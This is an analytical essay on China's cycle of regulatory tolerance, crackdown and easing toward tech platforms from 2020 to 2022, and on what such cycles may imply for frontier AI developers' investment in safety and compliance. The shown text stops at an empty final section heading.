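# Cycles of regulatory tolerance and sudden crackdown, and their lessons for AI safety rules

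## The cycle of tolerance and crackdown, and the investment it may affect

Governments sometimes leave a new industry mostly alone for years, then act against it abruptly, and later relax again. China's treatment of Ant Group, a payments and lending affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, shows how quickly tolerance can end. Ant launched its consumer credit products in 2015 under light supervision, and 500 million people used them in the year to June 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Just spend’ and ‘just borrow,’ Jack Ma told China’s youth* (2021). That November, the company was about to list its shares at a valuation of roughly $310 billion. *China’s markets welcome homegrown tech* (McGregor, 2020) called it the largest such offering ever. The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing two days before trading was due to begin. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant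 Group* (2020) cites a meeting to which regulators had summoned Ant's controller and top executives, and "a change in the regulatory environment on financial technology".

In *How China Regulates Tech*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese regulation, predicted a similar pattern for artificial intelligence, with Chinese regulation staying very lax until something really bad happened. If AI companies expect this too, they may change what they spend on safety today, though it is not obvious in which direction. A company might prepare early for a crackdown, or it might use the lax years to grow and deal with a crackdown only if one comes.

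### Tolerance, crackdown and easing

A tolerance phase is a period in which regulators know about harms or breaches in an industry and could act against them, but mostly do not. They may still enforce some rules during this time. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022) describes Chinese platforms that paid small fines for shutting out competitors and kept doing it, treating the fines as a cost of doing business.

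A crackdown is a sudden, large rise in enforcement against an industry, faster than firms can adapt to it. Everyday usage is much looser, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing complains that journalists call almost any new police initiative a crackdown. The economics paper *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) uses the word more narrowly, requiring that police pick the target group arbitrarily and tell its members beforehand. Regulators, by contrast, often target an industry because something went wrong there, and they may give no warning.

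Many Chinese crackdowns are enforcement campaigns, in which the top leadership temporarily mobilises many agencies instead of relying on routine case-by-case work. Van Rooij's *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016) describes long periods in China with few inspections, weak sanctions and strong influence for the regulated firms, followed by short periods of intense and coercive enforcement. Van Rooij adds that Western governments also run enforcement campaigns. The terms "crackdown" and "campaign" differ in meaning, since one agency acting alone could crack down on an industry, and a government could hold campaigns on a schedule that firms come to expect.

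Easing is the later relaxation of enforcement, with or without a change in the written rules. Zhang told Hendrix that the Chinese technology crackdown lasted about 18 months, until the government sent clear signals of easing in early 2022. American financial regulation follows a similar pattern, which Coffee (2018), a law professor at Columbia, calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve" and traces back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. A financial crisis produces dramatic new legislation, and the industry then weakens the reforms. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) divides the decline into equivocal implementation, tepid enforcement and finally erosion of the statute. Coffee's curve starts with new laws, whereas the Chinese cycle depends mainly on how hard agencies enforce. In both, firms can notice weaker enforcement well before anyone repeals a rule.

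Easing may not be the last stage of the cycle either. In May 2026, China's market regulator launched a nationwide campaign against excessive competition in food delivery, livestream commerce and some manufacturing (MLex, 2026). Whether this counts as a new crackdown depends on the definition of the term.

### Telling a crackdown from other kinds of tightening

Regulation can tighten in at least three other ways: gradually, through a new law with a long lead time, or through one large penalty on one firm. Four features help distinguish these from a crackdown.

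| | Speed | Agencies acting | Notice | Conduct at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crackdown | Weeks or months | Several at about the same time | Little or none | Long known and mostly tolerated |
| Gradual tightening | Years | Often one | Each step hints at the next | Old and new |
| New law with a long lead time | A jump on a known date | One or several | Months or years | Conduct after the date |
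| Single large penalty | Varies | Usually one | Varies | One firm's conduct |

Whether a rule change is sudden depends on how long firms need to adapt. On 2 November 2020, the day before the exchange halted Ant's listing, Chinese regulators published draft rules that would make online microlenders fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. Banks were then funding almost 98% of the loans that went through Ant, according to a company filing that Zhang cites. Going from about 2% to 30% takes a great deal of capital, which no lender of that size can raise in a few days. The same rule with a five-year transition would have been ordinary tightening.

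It can be hard to count the agencies involved in a crackdown. Zhang attributes those draft rules to four financial regulators, while Caixin's *Ahead of Ant Group’s Record IPO, China Tightens Online Microlending Rules* (2020) names two, the central bank and the banking and insurance regulator. It is probably better to count the agencies that act against firms than those that sign a document. By that measure, the Chinese crackdown still clearly involved multiple agencies, because the antitrust authority and the internet regulator opened their own investigations in the following months.

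A crackdown differs from an ordinary new law in how much notice firms get. Firms had years of notice before China's E-Commerce Law, which legislators passed in August 2018 after five years of debate, more than 100 public conferences and four rounds of review in the national legislature. China's more recent measures on AI companions, meaning services that simulate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, fall somewhere in between. Five agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) records that several major providers restricted or withdrew user-created characters in those three months, while other services stayed open with adjustments. The agencies acted together, as they might in a crackdown, but firms knew the rules and the date and had time to choose a response, so the measures count as a new law with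 a short lead time.

The crackdown on Ant was only partly a surprise. The central bank had been drafting stricter rules for financial technology companies since 2018 and issued a series of guidelines in the summer of 2020. Ant therefore had good reason to expect tighter rules, but it had no reliable way to know that the exchange would halt its listing that week. A general expectation of tighter rules is much less useful to a firm deciding when to spend money than a date and a list of requirements.

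The last feature is whether regulators punish conduct that they have long known about. Alibaba had pressed merchants since 2015 to sell on its platform and not on a rival's, a practice known as "choose one from two". Its competitor JD.com complained to the antitrust authority, which relied on other statutes with low maximum fines and did not open a formal antitrust investigation until December 2020. Four months later, it fined Alibaba almost $2.8 billion. Zhang notes that large cases of this type could previously take years. This sort of crackdown punishes firms for choices that looked safe when they made them, whereas a new law mostly applies to conduct that they can still avoid.

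The large fine on Alibaba counts as part of a crackdown because four central ministries then summoned 34 technology firms and told them to correct similar conduct within a month.

### Frontier developers, safety capacity and compliance capacity

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in the United States. Statutes need a definition that is easier to measure, and California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, uses computing power. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or begun to. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have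 extra duties. A company that trains efficiently might get close to the frontier with less computing power and so fall outside the legal definition. The law requires a state department to review the definitions every year, partly for this reason.

These companies regard the dangers as real. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning appears in the company's S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public.

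Safety capacity is what a company has in place to make serious harm from its models less likely: staff, tests, safeguards, security and monitoring. In practice this includes

- tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, with a threshold that sets off further precautions;
- safeguards that block such uses, and outside experts who try to break them;
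- security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves;
- people and tools that watch for dangerous behaviour, including when the company uses its own models internally.

Compliance capacity is the staff, records and procedures that let a firm meet its legal duties and prove that it does. Under the Californian law, for example, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

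The two overlap, because a company must run tests before it can report on them truthfully. But a firm can have plenty of one and little of the other. For a Chinese company that wanted to release a chatbot in 2024, *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists a review by the internet regulator and other bodies, possible further approvals from sector regulators, and compliance with privacy law. Only 546 AI models had completed registration by March 2024, 70 of them large language models. Zhang told Hendrix that the internet regulator's main priority was to keep content in line with communist values. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that few Chinese AI laws so far dealt with frontier AI. These rules suggest that a company could employ a large and competent approvals department and still be unable to tell whether its model would help someone build a weapon, though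 they aren't evidence that any particular firm is in this position.

The opposite mismatch, where safety work is better than its documentation, also occurs, at least in a milder form. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. A laboratory with excellent tests and poor records would do badly if an inspector asked for the paperwork.

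### Does an expected cycle bring investment forward or push it back?

Early investment means spending on safety or compliance capacity before a rule or an enforcement action requires it. The question is whether a frontier AI developer that expects a cycle of tolerance and crackdown invests sooner or later than it would under steady enforcement with the same average cost to firms.

Suppose that under steady enforcement a developer with weak safeguards loses $10 million every year. Under a cycle of tolerance and crackdown, it loses nothing in nine years out of ten and $100 million in the other, and it cannot predict which year that will be. The average loss is $10 million a year in both cases. Does the developer under the cycle build proper safeguards earlier, later or at the same time? The averages need to be equal because otherwise the comparison would mostly show that firms respond to more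 enforcement, which nobody doubts. Even with equal averages, the two cases may differ in how much of the loss good safeguards would avert. A crackdown that hits careful and careless firms alike may cost the industry as much as steady enforcement does but give firms far less reason to prepare.

An example from Eeckhout and colleagues shows that the pattern of enforcement can affect how many people offend even when the amount of enforcement stays the same. Suppose that 50 of 100 citizens never offend and the other 50 offend unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they check at random, nobody is certain to be caught, so all 50 potential offenders offend. If they instead announce that they will check only brown-eyed citizens, who make up half of each group, the number who offend falls to the 25 potential offenders without brown eyes.

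That result favors crackdowns, but it depends on targets knowing that they are targets before they act, and on detection being certain. A frontier developer may never face those conditions. The example also holds police effort equal, but not the burden on offenders. The police catch about 25 people with random checks and nobody with the announced crackdown, because the people targeted by the crackdown have stopped offending. The result therefore doesn't automatically apply to a comparison in which the two regimes place the same burden on firms.

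Zhang writes, however, that earlier enforcement campaigns in China had few long-term deterrent effects because the market expected them to be temporary. A developer that expects a crackdown to be temporary has a reason to wait for it to end.

If the cycle brings investment forward, we would expect developers to hire safety staff, run tests and set up reporting systems during the tolerance phase, and to do more of this than similar developers under steady enforcement. Board papers or budgets that tied the spending to an expected crackdown would help confirm the cause, since companies also spend early to win cautious customers or because they are afraid of what they are building.

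If the cycle delays investment, spending should stay flat while problems are widely known and then jump once enforcement starts. The flat period is better evidence of delay than the jump, since firms respond to enforcement under any system, but only if the firm had reason to expect a crackdown and could have afforded to prepare. A drop in spending when enforcement eases would suggest reversible compliance, a change in behaviour that a firm can undo cheaply once scrutiny ends. Any effect on behaviour that outlasts the crackdown is residual deterrence, and it could count as early investment for the next round.

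Evidence from the first few months of a crackdown is therefore weak. The Cato Institute (2022) argues that the immediate effects of enforcement in general can mislead, because firms have not yet had time to find ways around the new regime. *Regularized campaigns as a new institution*, a study of Chinese environmental inspections, offers better evidence. It uses confidential government data on individual firms and finds that economically influential firms broke more standards and faced fewer penalties than others before the central inspections began. These gaps narrowed once the inspections became regular, and they stayed narrower between inspections. This is evidence that campaigns can change behaviour in quiet periods. But regular inspections are much more predictable than the sudden action against Ant, and narrower gaps in pollution compliance do not show that any firm invested before it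 had to.

Data on AI developers would also have to separate safety spending from compliance spending. If a company expecting a crackdown doubles its legal staff without changing its testing, the cycle has brought forward investment in compliance but has not improved safety.

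## Why China left its internet platforms largely alone until 2020

Chinese officials had heard complaints about the country's internet platforms for years before they cracked down in late 2020, and they could already have used an existing law against some of the conduct. Zhang explains the delay with two models, one in the 2022 article and one in the book *High Wire* (2024). In both, leaders who lack detailed knowledge oversee regulators who avoid risk. A rival explanation is that the agencies were too weak and divided to act until the government reorganised them in 2018. The two explanations predict different dates for the change, and on the whole the record fits Zhang's better.

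### How tolerance sustains itself

The 2022 model has five elements, which Zhang abbreviates to HAPPY. The regulatory process is hierarchical, the top leaders are adaptable, the regulators are parochial, the firms are pliant, and the public has to "yelp" to be heard. Parochial regulators pursue their own agency's narrow, short-term interests. Pliant firms obey orders but also work to change them. Hierarchy matters most because, in Zhang's view, it partly produces the other four.

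China's tolerance of its internet platforms began with a signal from the top leadership. Economic growth had slowed after the 2008 financial crisis, and the leadership saw online platforms as a new source of growth. In 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched "Internet Plus", a five-year plan to bring data and cloud computing into older industries, and ministries and local governments hurried to publish their own plans. In each of its annual work reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020, the government promised a tolerant and cautious approach to regulating platforms. The last report came out in May 2020, about five months before the crackdown.

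Regulators follow such signals closely because their superiors decide their careers. Waiting is usually safer for an official than damaging a favoured industry. President Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, which began in 2012, made officials even more cautious, since any new initiative could turn out to be a mistake. Yan (2025), reviewing *High Wire*, calls the result "lazy governance" and adds that local governments also protected the large platforms.

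Officials who have not dealt with a problem also have little reason to report it. Zhang told Hendrix that information tends to get lost or distorted as it travels up the hierarchy, so the leaders learn of trouble late. According to Zhang, the financial regulators took Ant's case to the highest level only after Jack Ma, the company's founder, attacked China's financial regulation in a speech in October 2020.

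While officials were drafting the E-Commerce Law, Alibaba and its rival Tencent sent reports through informal channels to Xi and to Premier Li Keqiang, who endorsed the companies' view that the law should help the industry develop. Internet companies also paid for academics' projects and conferences. The final law dropped or weakened many of the stricter duties in the early drafts. The rules for ride-hailing companies were also relaxed. A 2015 draft would have made the companies sign labour contracts with their drivers, but the final rules let them choose what kind of contract to offer.

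Zhang also describes less formal kinds of influence. Politically connected investors could buy into platforms early, which gave them a reason to oppose regulation that would lower the value of their shares. Platforms hired former regulators, who knew what their old departments were planning. Ant also exploited disagreements between agencies. It earned almost 90% of its revenue from financial services but presented itself as a technology company. The central bank wanted to supervise it as a financial holding company, but the securities regulator wanted a large listing for Shanghai's new technology market and fast-tracked Ant's application.

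Users and workers had much less influence. Shoppers who lose a few yuan rarely complain formally in any country, and in China censorship and weak civic groups leave them fewer other ways to object. The leadership does allow some complaints, partly because it needs citizens to tell it what officials will not, but these usually led to change only after a scandal. After drivers on a hitchhiking service run by the ride-hailing company Didi raped and murdered several passengers, public anger led Didi to close the service, and regulators in several large cities ordered better screening of drivers.

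### What the dynamic pyramid adds

The 2022 article appeared before the cycle was complete and mainly explains the swing from lax to harsh enforcement. The "dynamic pyramid" in *High Wire* keeps the same four groups of players (leaders, regulators, firms and the public) but reduces the five elements to three: hierarchy (the structure of the system), volatility (how enforcement swings) and fragility (the results). By fragility, Zhang means that even well-intentioned intervention tends to provoke a market backlash and cause unintended damage.

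Fragility is the main addition because it explains why the swings in regulation repeat. In Yan's summary, each intervention creates the conditions for the next, though how it does so is less clear. Yeo (2025), in another review of *High Wire*, describes a loop in which centralised power produces erratic enforcement, which erodes market confidence, and the leadership then uses the loss of confidence to justify more intervention. But this loop alone would not produce the easing that followed. The damage seems more likely to push leaders back to favouring growth, which would give regulators a new reason to be careful with the industry.

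Neither model can predict when a crackdown will start. "Adaptable" leaders might change course in any year, and Zhang identifies Ma's speech as the trigger only in hindsight.

### Mergers that nobody reviewed

China's tolerance of its internet platforms is most clearly documented in mergers. The Anti-Monopoly Law, in force since 2008, requires companies to report large mergers to regulators and wait for clearance before closing them. According to *Failure To File Reportable Mergers* (Deng and Emch, 2021), companies must report a merger if their combined annual revenue exceeds 10 billion yuan worldwide or 2 billion yuan in China, and each has revenue of more than 400 million yuan (about $62 million) in China. The duty also applies when one company acquires control of another without buying all of it.

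Many platform deals exceeded these thresholds but went unreviewed because of how the platforms were structured. China restricts foreign investment in internet businesses, so platforms that wanted foreign capital used a set of contracts known as a variable interest entity, or VIE, to get round the restriction. Foreign investors buy shares in a holding company, usually in a tax haven such as the Cayman Islands. The holding company sets up a subsidiary in China. The subsidiary signs contracts with a separate Chinese company, which runs the business and agrees to pass its profits to the subsidiary. The investors thus receive the profits of a business they do not legally own.

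The authorities had neither banned this arrangement nor endorsed it. Clearing a merger that involved a VIE might have looked like an endorsement, and according to Zhang no department wanted to give one. Slaughter and May's *Changing winds* confirms that companies understood merger filings involving VIEs to be "unacceptable", possibly for this reason. K&L Gates' *Rising Antitrust Enforcement Activities in China's Internet Sector* (2021) says that companies filed very few VIE deals, if any, before 2020.

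Zhang writes that Alibaba and Tencent made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the authority, and that Tencent alone had invested in more than 800 companies by 2019. These figures overstate how many deals should have been reviewed, since many of the stakes were probably too small to give control or involved companies below the revenue thresholds. The penalties that followed give a firmer minimum. Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China* (2022) counts more than 100 penalties in 2021 for failure to notify, over 80 of them involving platform companies.

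Some of the earlier leniency applied to all companies. Deng and Emch note that the authorities first penalised a company for failing to notify in December 2014, more than six years after the law took effect. They issued 59 such decisions in the next six years and never imposed the maximum fine, which was only 500,000 yuan (about $76,000). But internet companies seem to have had extra protection. The China Project's *China fines three large internet companies for Anti-Monopoly Law violations* describes the fines of December 2020 as the first on Chinese internet companies. Deng and Emch count 51 decisions in about the next half-year, 45 of them internet-related.

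The companies' lawyers had real doubts about the law, but the antitrust authority could have resolved them much earlier. In April 2020 it accepted a filing for a joint venture that involved a VIE and the restaurant company Yum China, and it approved the deal in July, according to Freshfields' *SAMR fines companies for failing to notify VIE-related transactions* (2020). It did this without a new statute, then applied its position to old deals, including one from 2014.

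### Light treatment of online finance

In online finance, regulators sometimes helped the platforms as well as leaving them alone. Alipay, Alibaba's payment service, held a buyer's money until the goods arrived, which made strangers willing to trade online. Its legal position was so uncertain that Ma spoke of being ready to go to jail for it. In 2010 the central bank issued rules recognising such services, which were already operating, and it licensed Alipay the following year. In 2013 Alibaba launched Yu'e Bao, a money market fund that paid Alipay customers more than banks did. Zhang reports that the central bank supported the fund's early growth to liberalise the financial market, and set limits on it only in 2017. This support looks more like a policy choice than bureaucratic inertia.

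Peer-to-peer lending, in which a website matches savers with borrowers without a bank, went much worse. The number of platforms rose from 50 in 2011 to 2,595 in 2015, when they arranged almost $100 billion in loans, about three times the American total. Existing financial rules did not cover them, and it was unclear which agency was in charge. Then Ezubao, one of the largest, turned out to be a Ponzi scheme. More than 900,000 users lost almost 50 billion yuan, and people protested in 34 cities. The banking regulator introduced a full set of rules in 2016, and by late 2020 regulators had closed almost all of the industry.

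This episode partly fits Zhang's account, since the authorities acted after a crisis that nobody could hide. But it also casts doubt on the claim that leaders lacked information. In 2017, after the lending frauds and trouble at several financial conglomerates, the leadership created a committee under a vice premier to coordinate the financial regulators, so it knew that financial innovation could fall outside any one agency's oversight. Leaders may not have known the details of Ant's lending, but ignorance can't be the main reason they tolerated the company for three more years. They probably still thought the growth was worth the risk.

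### Did the agencies lack the power to act?

Until 2018, three agencies enforced the Anti-Monopoly Law. The Ministry of Commerce reviewed mergers, the National Development and Reform Commission handled conduct involving prices, and the State Administration for Industry and Commerce dealt with most other abuses. In March 2018, the government moved all three functions into a new State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). The government also merged the banking and insurance regulators, gave the central bank the job of drafting the main rules for both industries, and put the internet regulator directly under the Communist Party's Central Committee.

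The agencies may have tolerated the platforms before 2018 because they could do little else. When authority is divided, each agency can leave a hard case to the others, and a company can play them off against each other, as Ant did. If this explanation is right, enforcement should have started to rise soon after the March 2018 reorganisation, and faster at the agencies that gained more power. If enforcement depended instead on a signal from the leaders, it should have stayed low after the reorganisation and then risen in several fields at once, with the extra staff arriving later.

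The events look more like the latter. More than two and a half years passed between the reorganisation and the halt to Ant's listing. Major cases in finance, antitrust and data security then followed within about nine months, although the reorganisation had centralised these fields to very different degrees. When SAMR fined Alibaba in April 2021, it had only about 40 antitrust staff, according to The Standard's *China's competition watchdog bulks up*, and planned to add 20 to 30. That October, Global Times' *China's market regulator adds staff in antitrust bureau as crackdown continues* reported that 18 of the agency's 33 planned recruits for 2022 would go to the antitrust bureau.

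China's antitrust authority greatly increased enforcement in 2021 despite its small staff. Li (2022) reports that it closed 175 cases that year, 61.5% more than the year before, which implies about 108 in 2020. Fines rose from 450 million yuan to 23.6 billion. Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan accounted for 92% of the 2021 fines, but the remaining 2 billion or so was still more than four times the 2020 total. Case counts exaggerate what 40 people could do, because most investigations of unreported mergers begin when a company reports itself, and these need much less work than a case like Alibaba's. The agency also planned to borrow staff from other bodies.

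Incapacity alone does not explain why the state left technology companies largely unregulated, because agencies had also managed difficult work before 2018 when the target or the subject suited the leadership. In 2015 the National Development and Reform Commission fined the American chip company Qualcomm for abusing its dominant position, and Qualcomm offered to cut its royalty rates for Chinese licensees by 35%. The Cyber Security Law, which the leaders considered urgent, took one year to draft, while the E-Commerce Law took five.

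The reorganisation still explains why the agencies were preparing to enforce before they had permission to punish anyone, which Zhang's models do not. The central bank was drafting stricter rules for financial technology in 2018, and SAMR published proposed amendments to the Anti-Monopoly Law in January 2020. SAMR then accepted the VIE filing that April, a month before the State Council again promised tolerance. If regulators had only waited for orders, they would have done none of this before the autumn of 2020. A platform that watched the regulators' paperwork instead of the leaders' speeches would have had about eight months' warning that VIE deals were no longer exempt.

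Labour protection also supports the capacity explanation. Responsibility for it remained divided among many ministries after 2018, and pressure from the top in 2021 produced guidelines for delivery and ride-hailing platforms but little enforcement. Yeo notes, however, that internal rivalries continued to weaken SAMR even after the merger that created it.

The two explanations are hard to separate completely because the same leaders controlled both the signals and the agencies. They ordered the reorganisation, which may have been an early sign that their priorities were changing. They also left the antitrust bureau with about 40 people during the years when they wanted little enforcement, so some of the agencies' weakness was a result of tolerance rather than an independent cause of it. The reorganisation probably made the crackdown faster and more coordinated, but the leaders' change of mind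 best explains why it came in late 2020.

### Which parts need an authoritarian state

Much of this could happen in a democracy, and Zhang says that regulatory delay is not unique to China. Legislators everywhere fail to anticipate new products, regulators need time to understand them, and all governments want growth. American technology companies lobby more openly than Chinese ones, including through campaign contributions. Uber and Airbnb also expanded in legal grey areas before seeking favourable rules. Former officials take jobs in the industries they regulated, and consumers with small losses rarely organise.

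Other parts depend more on China's political system. These are censorship and a single chain of command in which nearly every regulator answers to the same few leaders. Subordinates hide bad news in any large organisation, but a free press and independent civic groups give elected leaders other ways to hear it. American agencies also answer to different levels of government and have more independence from whoever is in office, so a change of mind among top leaders is less likely to change what they all do.

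The lack of strong courts affects how tolerance ends more than how long it lasts. Zhang points out that American judges often hear challenges to regulators, and that one dismissed federal and state antitrust suits against Facebook in June 2021 despite public pressure to act. Chinese companies seldom sue their regulators. Judicial review does little to make a hesitant agency start a case, and it may even prolong tolerance if the agency expects to lose. But it can stop a government from moving against a whole industry within a few months.

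## How China's crackdown of 2020–2022 ran, why it eased and what it left

The crackdown began when regulators halted Ant's share listing in November 2020. Within ten months it had spread to online retail, food delivery, ride-hailing, private tutoring and video games. Several agencies took part, each using its own laws. The measures on tutoring and gaming set new limits on what companies could sell, rather than punishing breaches of existing rules.

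| Date | Target | Authority | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Ant | Shanghai Stock Exchange, after a meeting with four financial regulators | Listing rules | Listing halted |
| April 2021 | Alibaba | SAMR, the market regulator | Anti-Monopoly Law | Fine of 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) |
| July 2021 | Tutoring companies | Communist Party and State Council offices | Policy document | End of for-profit tutoring in school subjects |
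| August 2021 | Game companies | National Press and Publication Administration | Agency notice | About three hours of play a week for under-18s |
| October 2021 | Meituan | SAMR | Anti-Monopoly Law | Fine of 3.4 billion yuan ($530 million) |
| July 2022 | Didi | Cyberspace Administration | Cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws | Fine of 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) |

### From one listing to a whole industry

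When the exchange halted Ant's listing, regulators told the company to change how it did business but did not fine it at that point. In December 2020, according to Zhang, four financial regulators ordered Ant to separate its payment service from its lending, hold capital against all its financial services, and reorganise as a financial holding company. Ant was slow to comply, so in April 2021 regulators summoned it again, along with twelve other financial technology companies, and gave more specific orders.

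SAMR published draft antitrust guidelines for platforms about a week after the exchange halted Ant's listing. The State Council's Anti-Monopoly Commission issued the final version on 7 February 2021, according to PYMNTS's *Antitrust Regulation Insight*. SAMR then fined Alibaba 4% of its domestic sales and Meituan 3% of its own for forcing merchants into exclusive deals. The law allowed fines of between 1% and 10% of a company's annual sales. In July 2021 SAMR also blocked a merger between Huya and Douyu, the two largest platforms for streaming video games, and made Tencent's music business give up exclusive contracts with record companies.

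Didi's case was about data. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, had reportedly urged the company to complete a security review before selling shares in New York. Didi listed anyway on 30 June 2021. Two days later the agency announced an investigation, and then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Zhang reads the timing as deliberate retaliation. When the agency fined Didi a year later, it cited three laws, two of which had come into force only after the investigation began. The violations it described went back to 2015, so the two newer laws can have covered only the last part of them, and Didi could not have designed its earlier compliance work around those laws.

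Tutoring companies had even less chance to prepare. On 24 July 2021 the Party and the State Council published a policy to reduce schoolchildren's homework and tutoring. Companies teaching school subjects to children of compulsory school age had to become non-profits, could no longer raise money on the stock market, and could not teach those subjects at weekends or in the holidays. New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed about 60,000 people that year, according to its founder. Better compliance would not have saved those jobs, because the government had decided that the business itself was harmful.

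Game companies coped better. A 2019 rule already limited children to 90 minutes on an ordinary day, so the companies had systems for checking players' ages. When the government cut the allowance to one hour a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, they mostly just had to change the settings. Most of their revenue also came from adults. But they could do nothing when the authorities stopped approving new games between July 2021 and April 2022.

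### How campaign enforcement works

A campaign starts with an unmistakable signal to officials. On 31 October 2020, a financial committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that regulators should treat similar financial activities alike, whoever carried them out. On 11 December, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, made antitrust enforcement and the prevention of "excessive expansion of capital" a priority for 2021.

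The second phrase has no legal definition, and an agency could fit almost any complaint about a large company into it. Vigorous enforcement became the safer choice for officials who had previously avoided risk by doing little. An agency that leads a successful campaign can also ask for more money, staff and authority. SAMR's antitrust bureau rose in rank in November 2021, with reported plans to grow to 100 officials and eventually 150.

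Zhang gives several examples of agencies reaching beyond their remit. In January 2021 the central bank drafted rules for online payments that included antitrust provisions and the possible break-up of a dominant company. The bank had no power to enforce the Anti-Monopoly Law, which in any case did not allow break-ups for abuse of dominance. When SAMR fined Alibaba, it also issued "administrative guidance" with sixteen requests, which covered data protection and consumer disputes as well as competition. JD.com, which SAMR had not accused of anything comparable, publicly promised to comply better with five different laws, all of which SAMR was responsible for.

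Much of the pressure was informal in this way. In May 2021 eight ministries summoned ten ride-hailing and delivery companies and urged them to lower their charges to drivers and merchants. Didi replied that it took more than 30% of the fare on only 2.7% of orders, and that its overall margin was 3.1%. All ten companies nevertheless promised to review their practices. The ministries did not have to show that high commissions were illegal. Such guidance and meetings also give a company little to challenge in court, even if it were willing to sue its regulator.

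State newspapers added to the pressure. After Ma's speech, a paper affiliated with the central bank published three days of commentary rebutting it. Another official paper used Marx's theory of surplus value to attack the technology industry's practice of working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week.

Zhang warns that this system tends towards over-enforcement. Demands with little or no basis in statute, such as lower commissions, and the tutoring policy, which wiped out careful and careless companies alike, are stronger evidence of this than the fines. The fines are weak evidence because SAMR stayed in the lower half of the legal range for Alibaba and Meituan, imposed only tiny fines for unreported mergers, and did not undo any of the old deals.

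### Why the leadership acted in late 2020

There are at least four explanations for the leaders' change of mind in late 2020.

Financial risk is the best explanation for the action against Ant. Banks were supplying nearly all the money that Ant lent, and the central bank would have had to rescue any that failed. Leaders had already dealt with the collapse of peer-to-peer lending and with trouble at two indebted conglomerates, HNA and Anbang. They also had reason to act before Ant's listing, because once ordinary investors owned its shares, any tightening would have cost them money. But financial risk does not explain why the state then moved to regulate homework and video games.

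Many Western commentators saw the crackdown as the Party reasserting control over private business. This explanation fits the breadth of the campaign much better, including the action against Didi, whose data on journeys in China worried officials once the company had American shareholders. State bodies also took small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of Alibaba and of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The Alibaba stakes came in early 2023, after enforcement had started to ease, so control was probably a goal in its own right. However, the Party had also wanted control in 2015, when it was promoting the same companies, so that motive cannot explain why its policy changed suddenly.

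A third theory is factional conflict. The Wall Street Journal, which Zhang cites, reported in 2021 that the authorities had looked into who stood to gain from Ant's listing. If the beneficiaries included families connected to President Xi's rivals, Xi had a reason to stop it. That might help explain the action against Ant, but extending the theory to Meituan, Didi and the whole tutoring industry would require a very large network of patrons. Zhang treats it as speculation, and outsiders have few ways to test it.

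The last explanation is that the leadership felt China could withstand the economic damage. The economy had recovered quickly from the first wave of COVID-19, and in October 2020 the government reported growth of 4.9% for the third quarter, while most large economies were shrinking. Chinese platforms already dominated their home market, where internet censorship protected them from foreign rivals. Officials were also more interested in semiconductors and other technologies that the United States might withhold than in shopping apps. Zhang describes a gradual shift in priorities from growth towards nationalism and social stability.

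Confidence cannot fully explain the crackdown, because it does not give a government a reason to attack its most successful companies. But it is the only one of the four explanations that also predicts when the crackdown would ease. The most plausible account is that harms and financial risk gave the government its reasons to act, confidence removed the main argument for waiting, and Ma's speech determined the week the crackdown began. The desire for control then helped the campaign spread to industries where financial risk was not an issue.

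### Why enforcement eased from 2022

By March 2022 that confidence had gone. Property developers were defaulting, cities were going into lockdown, and investors feared that American regulators, unable to inspect Chinese companies' audits, would expel the companies from New York's exchanges. On 16 March Liu He's committee promised to finish the "rectification" of the large platforms soon. It also told agencies to coordinate with financial regulators before adopting policies that could move the markets, which implied they had not been doing so. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, rose by more than 20% that day. In late April the Politburo promised to replace the special campaign with "normalised" supervision.

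Economic trouble is a better explanation for the easing than the government having finished its crackdown, since the investigation of Didi was still open and Ant had not completed its reorganisation. Growth in 2022 was 3%, against a target of about 5.5%, and urban youth unemployment had reached nearly 20% by July. The crackdown had caused only part of this, but the leadership could reassure technology investors with a single announcement. It had no quick remedy for the property market and was unwilling to give up its COVID restrictions until December.

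Easing took much longer than the crackdown. Didi's fine came four months after the March announcement, and its app returned to the stores only in January 2023. Ant was fined about 7.1 billion yuan in July 2023. Each fine closed a case, which may have reassured investors more than continued silence would have. In December 2023 the games regulator published draft limits on spending in online games. Share prices fell sharply, and within weeks the draft was gone from the regulator's website. KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda* reports that SAMR declared Alibaba's three-year rectification over on 30 August 2024. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders.

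The written law became stricter during this period. An amended Anti-Monopoly Law, in force from August 2022, raised the maximum fine for failing to report a merger from 500,000 yuan to 5 million if the merger did not harm competition, and to 10% of annual sales if it did. A company that looked only at the statute would have concluded that the crackdown was getting worse.

### Effects on investment, new companies and market value

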